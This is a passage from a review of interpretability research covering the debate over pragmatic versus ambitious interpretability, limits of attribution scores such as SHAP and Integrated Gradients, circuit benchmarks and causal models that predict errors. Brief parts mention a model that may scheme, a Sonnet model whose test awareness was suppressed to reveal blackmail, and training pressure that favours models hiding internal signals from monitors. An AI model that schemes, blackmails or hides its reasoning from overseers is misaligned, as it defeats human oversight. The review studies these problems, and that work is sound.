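Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a related standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not have made otherwise. They rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how well the evidence shows that the action helps.

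They rank the GPT-2 name circuit low on both dimensions, though they value it as groundwork. A study in which grandmasters were taught new chess concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero ranks high on both. Some proposals are concrete but untested, such as some methods for verifying scientific models to build trust in their predictions.

Orgad and colleagues name five domains in which knowing why a model behaves as it does should give a particular advantage:

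- failures that larger models don't cure, such as hallucination
- alignment, including checks for hidden backdoors
- surgical interventions, which repair one behaviour and leave the others alone
- the design of new architectures, where developers now rely on trial and error
- the translation of internal signals into concepts that, say, a radiologist can use

These are mostly opportunities rather than achievements. The paper itself describes surgical interventions as not yet fully practical. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable.

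Like Google DeepMind, Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, which often steer language models better on the AxBench benchmark. They also ask whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact and whether a finding applies to other models. But they count any practical benefit, including better performance, while Google DeepMind prioritizes safety. They are also more demanding about alignment, which they think nobody can fully establish without interpretability.

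### The case for understanding first

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after Google DeepMind's post, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding networks. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly, so a programmer may notice several false assumptions at once. Gao expects this advantage to matter most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between hypotheses, for instance when a model may be scheming.

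He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a fix works has a better idea of when it will stop working.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test, for example, whether a circuit still explains a behaviour when everything outside it is ablated in stricter ways. His team's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Their circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss. Gao compares them with the name circuit, which has two dozen or more heads of 64 channels each, while his team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

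This is progress toward clearer circuits, but it comes from new models built to be easy to interpret. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Gao accepts that his current method can't scale that far, and hopes that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics the field can devise. He takes this as room for improvement, but it also shows how far away full understanding is.

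One reader replied to Gao that no person could keep in mind all the detail that an AI system has learned about the world. Another defended him, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because using a signal from inside a model to change its behaviour creates pressure that favours models in which the signal is hidden. A deeper understanding, on this view, might be harder to evade.

In *In Defense of Curiosity*, the interpretability researcher David Bau (2025) used the story of Venetian glassmaking to respond to Nanda. Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument as a case for curiosity-driven research, since we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful action. A reply to Google DeepMind's post made a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should work this way,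 but it thinks too many already do. It recommends that they stop after a set period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that confirms the insight.

In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to combining the two aims. Working with a model's internals has overhead that prompting doesn't, yet researchers who do it must still beat prompting on the chosen metric. He expects researchers to use the metric to decide which projects continue, and eventually to stop asking separately whether a project taught us anything about the model. Google DeepMind's rules leave room for understanding, because they count a correct prediction about a mechanism as a proxy task. But the team also writes that most insights about today's models are not directly useful and serve mainly to show which methods work, so researchers who want to understand a current model for its own sake have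 reason to worry.

### When success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues accept that proxies are useful but ask when success on one tells us anything about other situations. Their answer is that researchers should state three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question
- the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations they allow
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart

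They illustrate the last idea with two iron filings, one magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, only interventions on the inner variables of networks A and B can distinguish them.

The estimand in the refusal example from the first section depends on the rung. Here h stands for the activations of one layer and h* for a value that a researcher gives them:

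| Rung | Estimand | A positive result supports | It doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Probability of refusal given h, compared with the overall rate | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Probability of refusal when h is set to h*, compared with the overall rate | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
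| Counterfactual | The answer to one particular prompt if h had been h* | The change would have produced a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

Suppose a team's proxy task is to raise a model's refusal rate on known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying), and a steering vector succeeds. The vector might represent harm, or it might represent a quirk of wording that those jailbreaks share. Either would explain the success on the proxy, but only the first gives much reason to expect the vector to work on a new jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

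This problem arose in the Sonnet case. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so whether the model mentioned tests was not enough to determine which vector to trust. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that the successful vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this. One could check by subtracting the same vector when the model already believes it is talking to a real user. If this only removes the suspicion of a test, the model's behaviour should hardly change.

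Controlling a model does not require a complete explanation of it. Joshi and colleagues think that steering may need only the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating individual elements. Their framework explains known failures well, but they acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether it predicts new ones.

### Where the predictions differ

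This dispute is largely about how researchers should spend their time, but partly about what experiments will find. If attribution scores are good explanations, changing the inputs with the highest scores should affect the model's output most, and people who see the scores should predict that output better. Those who add a causal graph of the inputs expect it to improve predictions about actions in the world. Pragmatists make no such general forecast and would compare the scores with the results of changing an input and running the model again.

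Pragmatists disagree most sharply with researchers who look for mechanisms inside the network. Those researchers expect that finding where a network computes something will show where to change it, and that a repair based on a tested mechanism will work better on new inputs than one found by trial and error. Pragmatists think prompting, fine-tuning or a crude steering vector will often work just as well.

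The two sides also differ on what happens when several causal models fit the same evidence. A pragmatist expects little harm as long as the chosen intervention keeps passing its tests. Joshi and colleagues predict that the intervention will fail on inputs where those models imply different effects for it.

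## Whether attribution scores predict the effect of a change

The toy function y = (a + b) × c returns 9 at a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give c a score of 4.5, but setting c to 0 lowers the output by 9, and doubling c raises it by 9. Somebody who read the score as the effect of removing c would expect only half the actual drop.

The score is too small because it is a share of credit. Setting a, b or c to 0 lowers the output by 3, 6 or 9 respectively. These effects add up to 18, twice the output, because each of the products a × c and b × c becomes 0 when either of its factors is 0. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 9, so no complete method can give all three effects as its scores.

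In this case, every score is exactly half the effect of removing the input, so the scores still rank the removals correctly. But they are misleading about small increases, since raising any of the three inputs by a tiny amount raises the output three times as much. For other functions, even the sign of a score can be wrong.

### Choosing between two hypotheses

To study how poorly attribution scores can predict the effect of a change, Bilodeau and colleagues treated the use of the scores as a statistical test. A user wants to know how a model responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, and has two hypotheses. For a loan applicant, the first might be that raising her credit score raises the model's output, and the second that raising it lowers the output. The user sees only the attribution scores φ and may apply any decision rule, including a randomized one. Let h(φ)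 be the probability that the user chooses the second hypothesis after seeing φ.

Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing the first hypothesis, for the least favourable model of which it is true. Sensitivity is the same for the second hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and chooses the second hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. A perfect rule would reach 2. The theorem is that for every attribution method that is complete and linear,

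specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. "Linear" has a slightly narrower meaning here than in the earlier list of axioms. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy both conditions.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values of the feature outside the range of interest. A baseline of all zeros usually does, and so does a training set with a single example outside the range. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that match either hypothesis near the input and consist of straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU units, which pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into 0,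 meet this assumption because they compute functions made of straight pieces.

### Why the theorem holds

A single feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whichever method we use. Here are four functions that start from f(0) = 0:

| Function | Score | Effect of raising t from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 1 | +0.1 |
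| Rises to 1.5 at t = 0.5, then falls with slope −1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Rises to 1 at t = 0.5, then stays level | 1 | 0 |
| Falls to −0.5 at t = 0.5, then rises with slope 1 | 0 | +0.1 |

The first two functions have the same score, but an applicant who wants a higher output would need to raise the feature under one and lower it under the other. The scores for the last two would mislead an auditor looking for features the model is sensitive to near this input.

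The general proof builds such pairs on purpose:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any target score φ.
2. Outside the range of interest, continue the function with a straight line. Changing the slope of this line changes the model's average output over the baseline, and therefore the score, but leaves the behaviour near the input alone. Some slope gives a score of exactly φ.
3. Do this once for each hypothesis with the same φ, and let the other features have no influence. The user now sees identical scores for both models and chooses the second hypothesis with the same probability, h(φ).
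4. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(φ) and sensitivity at most h(φ), so their sum is at most 1.

Conversely, two functions can respond identically to small changes in the input and still get different scores. At t = 1, the function t gets a score of 1, but a function that equals t near t = 1 and has the value −5 at the baseline gets a score of 6.

This is a worst-case result. One pair of models is enough to prove it, and training might rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages over a simple family of models. The models are f(t) = at² − t, evaluated at t = 1, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The slope at t = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is more than 0.5. The score is (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is more than 4. The score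 therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

### Eight datasets

To see what happens in trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three standard sets of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and drew 20 test examples. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the example in which that feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on all of them. This gave them the true answers to two questions:

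- Recourse: does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does? The user guesses from the signed score.
- Sensitivity: does the output vary more than it does for 80% of other features? The user guesses from the size of the score.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. With Integrated Gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, though often neither did well. On tabular data, plain gradients, averaged gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than random guessing. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

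The results for tables are more worrying, because lenders and doctors ask exactly these questions about columns in a table. The image test seems less relevant to practice, since few people want to know what happens if one pixel gets 10% brighter, and the researchers sampled only ten pixels at a time.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover features with only two values, such as a criterion that is either in force or not. But the inference is unsafe for those too, because a Shapley value is an average, and it can be zero for a criterion that helps in some combinations and harms in others.

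### Where scores are reliable, and a direct alternative

For linear models, all the usual methods recover the effect of any change. For any smooth function, gradients are also reliable if the change is small enough. Complete and linear methods have no such guarantee even for tiny changes, because their scores still depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. The question is still open for conditional Shapley values; Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold but say it would need a different proof.

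For everything else they recommend running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one samples values of the feature at random from the range of interest and checks whether the output moves. A model that ignores the feature never fails this test. Suppose that the output of a sensitive model moves by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and that its slope is never steeper than L. By their formula, n runs then detect the sensitivity with a probability of

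1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.6, so five runs give a 92% chance of detection.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten pixels might contain a watermark that the model has learned to rely on. If each pixel multiplies the chance of a hit by 0.4, a random sample succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 9,500, and a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large language model. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their test is inefficient for models with more structure, and that nobody has proved for which questions the faster alternatives give correct results.

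### Rankings that change with the random seed

Even a score that describes one model correctly may not describe the next version of it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider pairs of features that are strongly correlated, such as an applicant's income and her debt-to-income ratio. Each trained model gives every feature an overall importance, for instance its average absolute SHAP value. They ask for a ranking of the features that is

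- faithful, so that it puts j above k whenever the model gives j the higher importance
- stable, so that it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed
- complete, so that it puts one feature above the other in every pair

"Complete" in this list is unrelated to the axiom that scores add up to the output. The researchers proved that no ranking can have all three properties if retraining sometimes reverses the importance of two features. Suppose income matters more than the debt ratio in one model and less in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

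The proof is short, and its main interest is the premise that the training procedure treats the two features alike. Caraker and colleagues argue that reversals are then inevitable, because each order is equally likely. In their experiments, two retrained models ranked a pair of features in a breast-cancer dataset in opposite orders 48% of the time, and a survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Their predictions about the size of the imbalance were less accurate. For gradient-boosted trees and features with a correlation of 0.9, the basic theory predicts that the model uses the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

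This problem differs from the one Bilodeau and colleagues found, in which a score fails to determine how a single model behaves. Here every score may be right about its own model, but an applicant who spends a year improving the top-ranked feature may then be assessed by a retrained model that relies on the other feature. Caraker and colleagues summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both properties.

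Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models and averaging their importances, which brings reversals below 1%. Interchangeable features come out as ties. The 25 models can also be used to check whether the order of any two features is stable. The order counts as unstable if the average difference in importance divided by its standard error is below 1.96.

Averaging works well for a scientist who wants to know what models of this kind tend to learn, but it is less suitable for the applicant, whose application went to one particular model. The researchers also distinguish these two goals and recommend averaging for the first.

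### SHAP scores for internal features

Attribution methods can also score features inside a network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such scores on GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. They gave the model sentences from film reviews and trained two probes to predict from the autoencoder's features whether a review was positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features. They computed SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input scores for both probes.

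The experiment measured real effects by changing one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself, either setting it to 0 (ablation) or adding a fixed amount to it (steering). The effect was the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the neural-network probe, the rank correlations between the sizes of the scores were 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient-times-input. The correlations with the effects of steering were much lower:

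| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Linear | All three methods (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the values of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.41 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Attribution methods that start from the same function and the same baseline can easily agree and still be wrong about the effects. This experiment is clear evidence against treating agreement between methods as a sign that the scores are right, as researchers sometimes do.

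The design may make the scores look worse than they are, because the scores explain the probe while the effects come from GPT-2. The researchers chose this deliberately, since people want to learn about the language model. But a score could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test if GPT-2 uses the feature differently.

Second, the scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, each average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference, and therefore the sign of the score, is mostly due to chance. It isn't surprising that the averaged scores failed to predict direction, or that the plain weights did better.

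Scores for individual sentences avoid the second problem and predict the direction of ablation's effect better than averaged scores do, but still poorly. Among the features active in a given sentence, the correlation between the sentence's scores and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

In a further test, the researchers used 100 pairs of sentences in which they knew the cause of the change. They either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then tested whether the scores could distinguish features whose activation had changed from a random selection of other features. The AUC was 0.792 for additions, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's preference between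 the two words moved in the right direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. The position of the change could also matter, because they computed the scores at the last token, which comes right after an added word, whereas a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. These results come from one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

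### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Attribution does much better in a larger test that measures something different. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, first released in 2025, has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find the variables of a causal model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark. The circuit track uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and its tasks include the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science.

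Every input in the benchmark has a partner with a different correct answer. A method scores all the components of a network, or all the connections between them, and the benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Everything else takes the value it had on the partner input. Let m be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the partner's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

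(m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m of the full model − m with nothing kept)

so it is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for one that matches the full model. The main measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over circuit sizes from 0.1% of the network upwards. A random order gets about 0.25. These are results for connections on the name task:

| Source of the scores | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
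|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Patching each connection separately | 2.30 | 1.21 | not tested | not tested |

Integrated Gradients is far better than chance here. A second measure takes the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. On the name task, random orders are 0.69 to 0.75 away and Integrated Gradients only 0.01 to 0.04. (The two measures must reward different circuits, because a circuit with an average faithfulness of 1.85 can't also stay within 0.03 of 1.)

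This success is consistent with the impossibility theorem. In the theorem, the user asks about small changes near the input, but the score depends on a distant baseline. The benchmark uses the partner input as the baseline, and the test replaces activations with their values on that same input. A score that measures the difference between input and baseline is well suited to predicting the effect of replacing one with the other.

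Patching one connection at a time measures a real effect, but on Qwen it predicted the effect of patching many connections together less well than Integrated Gradients did (last row of the table). The toy function has the same problem, since removing all three inputs together lowers the output by 9, not 18.

### Learning the scores by intervention

A good reply to the criticism of attribution is to train the scores on the interventions they should predict. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this for the components of a language model. The network's parameters stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts one score s per component:

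1. Start with every score at 0.
2. Draw a base input, a source input and a random budget k, which is the number of components to keep.
3. Give each component a weight α = σ(s + c), where σ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Choose the constant c so that the weights add up to k.
4. Run the network on the base input. Each component outputs α times the value it computes plus (1 − α) times its value on the source input.
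5. Adjust the scores so that the network favours the base input's answer more strongly.
6. Repeat with new inputs and a new budget.

A larger budget raises every weight, so each circuit contains all the components of the smaller ones. A single list of scores therefore describes circuits of every size.

The method has a close mathematical link to Integrated Gradients, which we can see by treating the inputs of the toy function as components. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), the source (0, 0, 0), and the goal a high output. With weights on the three inputs, the output is (α_a + 2α_b) × 3α_c. All the scores start out equal, so all three weights equal t = k/3, and the output's slopes with respect to the weights are 3t, 6t and 9t. The first update moves each score in proportion to its slope minus the average slope, which gives −3t, 0 and 3t. Averaged over the two possible budgets, 1 and 2, the new scores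 are proportional to

- a: −1.5
- b: 0
- c: 1.5

These are the Integrated Gradients scores of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 with their average of 3 subtracted. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient descent has approximately this form in any large network, except that the middle of the path from source to base is weighted more heavily than its ends. Later steps start from unequal weights, so they measure what a component contributes when the network already keeps most of the high-scoring ones. Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path, never measures this.

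The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this method, because its scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding 10 to every score changes c by −10 and leaves the weights unchanged, so the total of the scores is arbitrary. If there is only one component, the budget alone determines its weight, so its score stays at 0. Linearity would then require a score of 0 for every component of any model that only adds up separate contributions. Arora and colleagues put more emphasis on letting the user define the task and then optimising for it directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

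A method that a theorem doesn't rule out may still fail, but Matryoshka Attribution has strong benchmark results. On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, its average circuit performance ratio is 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It leads on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. It also takes less computation than competing methods. For whole components, such as attention heads, it needs 500 training examples with one backward pass each.

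A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the reduced networks favour the right answer over the partner's answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can produce such a score. GPT-2's circuit for the name task contains a group of such heads, and a full account of how GPT-2 does the task should include them. Arad and colleagues therefore recommend the distance measure for explaining the model's whole algorithm, and the performance ratio for finding components that make it perform well.

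Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the ratio. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can make up for poor values at others. The measure also gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits containing at least half of the network account for half of the score, while those containing less than 1% of the network account for less than 1% of the score.

They therefore propose a second measure, compactness. It is the share of inputs on which the reduced network still favors the right answer, averaged so that each tenfold increase in circuit size counts equally. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution is sometimes ahead of Integrated Gradients and sometimes slightly behind, depending on the kind of component scored. A version of Matryoshka Attribution that samples small budgets more often beats Integrated Gradients on compactness but has a lower performance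 ratio. The improvement over older methods is therefore much smaller for anyone who wants a small circuit that preserves the model's answers.

The learned scores carry over to some related tasks. Arora and colleagues trained them on one task with Llama-3.1 8B and used the resulting ranking on another. This worked well among subtraction, addition and calculations with months, where the same two attention heads ranked near the top. This is some evidence that the scores reflect a shared mechanism and not just the training examples.

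The scores only rank components, so they predict which ones to keep but not how much the model's output will change. They also apply only to the kind of change used in training, which replaces activations with values from another input. To find out what happens when a component's output doubles, a researcher would have to train new scores or double the output and measure the effect.

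## Whether causal models of the computation hold on new inputs

Researchers test a causal model of a network on a limited set of inputs, often sentences built from a few templates. People who want to rely on the causal model usually care about untested inputs, including out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind not found in the data used to train the network or fit the causal model.

If a network solves a task by one general procedure, a causal model in terms of that procedure's variables should still apply to new inputs, because a typo or a different currency sign shouldn't stop the network from using the procedure.

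But a network may also use different procedures on different inputs. Suppose a network C computes y = (a + b) × c through the sum s = a + b, as network A does, when c is positive, and through the products a × c and b × c, as network B does, otherwise. Its outputs are always correct. A researcher who tests only positive values of c will find an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for s, no matter how many tests they run. But when c is negative, setting s to 10 doesn't change the output, because C doesn't use s on those inputs.

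### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues, who located the position variable for the name task in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wanted to know whether such variables help to predict when the model will answer wrongly. They used five tasks, with causal models from earlier research, and changed the prompts for each task in two ways:

| Task | Inner variable | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Give the name that isn't repeated | Its position, first or second | Names of Chinese poets; a reworded question |
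| Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | Another currency; typos |
| Name a city's country | The country | Japanese labels; both worked examples from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the answer | Options called Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta; an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A" |
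| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded request |

The changes leave the tasks the same but lower the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points, which is partly why the researchers chose them. For each change, they built a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and used AUC to measure how well a score separates the two.

### Counterfactual simulation

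Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the inner variable V is enough to produce the model's answer:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds V.
2. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and its activations in that subspace.
3. Run the model on one of the familiar prompts, with the recorded activations in place of its own.
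4. Work out from the new prompt's answer what value V should have, use the causal model to predict the output of the patched run, and check whether the two match.
5. Repeat with many familiar prompts. The score is the share of matches.

Suppose the new prompt is a story in which Li Bai and Du Fu work at a shop and Du Fu gives away a book. The model says that Li Bai receives it. If the model used V to get this answer, V should be "first". In one familiar prompt, John and Mary were at school and John gave a book to someone, so the usual answer is Mary. If V is set to its value from the new prompt, the answer should change to John. If the model answers as predicted on 19 out of 20 familiar prompts, the score is 0.95, and "Li Bai" is probably right. If most of the answers don't match the prediction, the model presumably found "Li Bai" in some other way, and the method predicts an error.

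In symbols, let B be everything in the activations outside V's subspace, and let Y be the answer. The method estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

by averaging over the familiar prompts, each of which supplies a different B.

The method requires no examples of wrong answers, which helps when a model rarely errs. But it assumes that right answers come from the known mechanism. It would wrongly predict errors for network C whenever c is negative, because C then gets the right answer without s. It can also miss an error if the model computes the wrong value of V and bases its answer on that value. Huang and colleagues sometimes avoid this by taking V's correct value from the prompt, but for the name task, anyone who can do that already knows the right answer. The method is more useful for a task like naming a city's country, where the causal model describes the steps but doesn't contain the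 facts.

### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation needs an extra run for every familiar prompt. Value probing avoids this cost:

1. Find V's subspace as before.
2. On the familiar prompts, train a linear classifier τ to tell from the activations in that subspace which value V has.
3. Apply the classifier to the new prompt's activations x, and use its highest probability as the score, maxᵢ τ(x)ᵢ.

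If the activations lie near the boundary between "first" and "second", the model probably hasn't represented either value clearly, and an error is more likely. Researchers can calculate the score before the model produces any output.

### How well the methods predicted errors

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes. The table shows the AUCs for seven of them. The confidence scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, and the table shows the best of four versions. The last column shows the better of two linear probes trained to recognise right answers from activations chosen without a causal model.

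| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Other probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names: Chinese poets | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Cities: Japanese labels | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Cities: examples from Suriname | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Exams: misleading extra option | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
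| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The gains were large for prices and names, and small for the Japanese labels and the reworded Harry Potter request. Confidence scores did better on longer Harry Potter passages. On exam questions with renamed options, an ordinary probe scored slightly higher, with an AUC of 0.78. Huang and colleagues think their methods gained little there because their causal model covered only the multiple-choice format.

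Ordinary probes often work well on familiar prompts but less well on new ones. A probe at the last word of the prompt had an AUC of 0.96 on familiar price prompts, but only 0.63 when the prompts used another currency. Many internal features correlate with right answers on familiar prompts. The few that still do so on new prompts are mostly those with a causal effect on the answer.

Confidence scores also became less reliable as the task got harder. When both worked examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and one version of the confidence score had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the same score had an AUC of 0.74. The AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 for all seven countries tested.

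These results are good evidence that causal models can be useful on new inputs, but some of the success depends on extra knowledge. For the price task, the researchers wrote a rule that extracts "yes" or "no" from the model's free text. Without the rule, counterfactual simulation scored 0.62 with the other currency, no better than confidence.

Value probing was usually worse than counterfactual simulation. One reason may be that a linear classifier can be very confident about activations far from any it was trained on.

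Some subspaces in early layers predicted errors on new prompts poorly despite a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), probably because the model computes the variables they represent easily whether or not its final answer is right. In such cases the causal model may still hold, and the mistake may happen in a later step.

The study's methods predict whether an answer is correct, but not which wrong answer to expect. They also require a known causal model. The researchers compared them with confidence scores and other probes, but not with input attributions.

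Predictions of this kind may not require intervention. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify bracket sequences using examples that fit more than one rule. They could predict a network's behavior on out-of-distribution sequences just by observing its attention patterns.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Language models are much worse at working out "two plus five" than 2 + 5. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English words, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian.

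The researchers wanted to know whether a model succeeds on a problem in words when it uses the same units as for digits. Their procedure is:

1. Pair each problem x, such as 44 + 22, with a version x′ in which the signs are flipped, 44 − 22. Record the model's own answers to both, right or wrong.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the answer to x over the answer to x′, and rescale this preference M so that it is 1 on x and 0 on x′.
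3. Give each unit i in the MLP layers the score (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ, where aᵢ is the unit's activation and the slope is the one on x′.
4. Average the scores over the problems in digits. The top 1% of units form the numeric circuit.
5. For a problem in words, add up the scores of the units in the numeric circuit. The total is the problem's loading.

Step 3 is a gradient attribution applied to units inside the network instead of input features. The "circuit" is only a list of units, and de Varda and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't specify what the units compute.

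Loading predicted success on individual problems. In English, its correlation with correctness was positive and significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38. The medians for Spanish and Italian were 0.32 and 0.29. Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low and higher when loading was high, though the model still often failed. This makes sense if the numeric circuit is necessary but not sufficient, since the model also has to read the number words correctly.

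Confident predictions of failure aren't impressive for Italian, because always predicting an error would be right about 93% of the time for the median model. They are more informative for English, where the median model solves over a third of the problems.

Because gradient scores are only approximations, the researchers also ran the interventions. While a model processed the flipped problem, they set the units of the numeric circuit to their values from the original problem and measured how much of the preference for the original answer returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, more of the preference returned on problems that the model solved than on the others. This link between recovery and solving the problem was much weaker for random sets of units.

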